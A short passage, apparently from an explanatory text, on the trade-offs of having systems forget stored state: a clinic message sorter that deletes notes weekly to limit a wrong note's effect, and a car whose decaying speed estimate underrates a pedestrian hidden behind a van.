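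The clinic could give its message sorter a similar property by deleting each note after a week, as long as the sorter can't copy old notes into new ones. A wrong note could then affect decisions for at most a week, and testers would need to consider only a week of messages.

Forgetting can be dangerous, though. Suppose a pedestrian walks behind a van at 1.5 metres per second, and the car records a speed of zero while its view is blocked. With a = 0.9, the estimate falls to 0.15 within 22 steps, so the car treats a pedestrian who is about to step into the road as almost motionless. The developer could instead keep h fixed while the view is blocked, but any error in the estimate would then last until the pedestrian reappeared.
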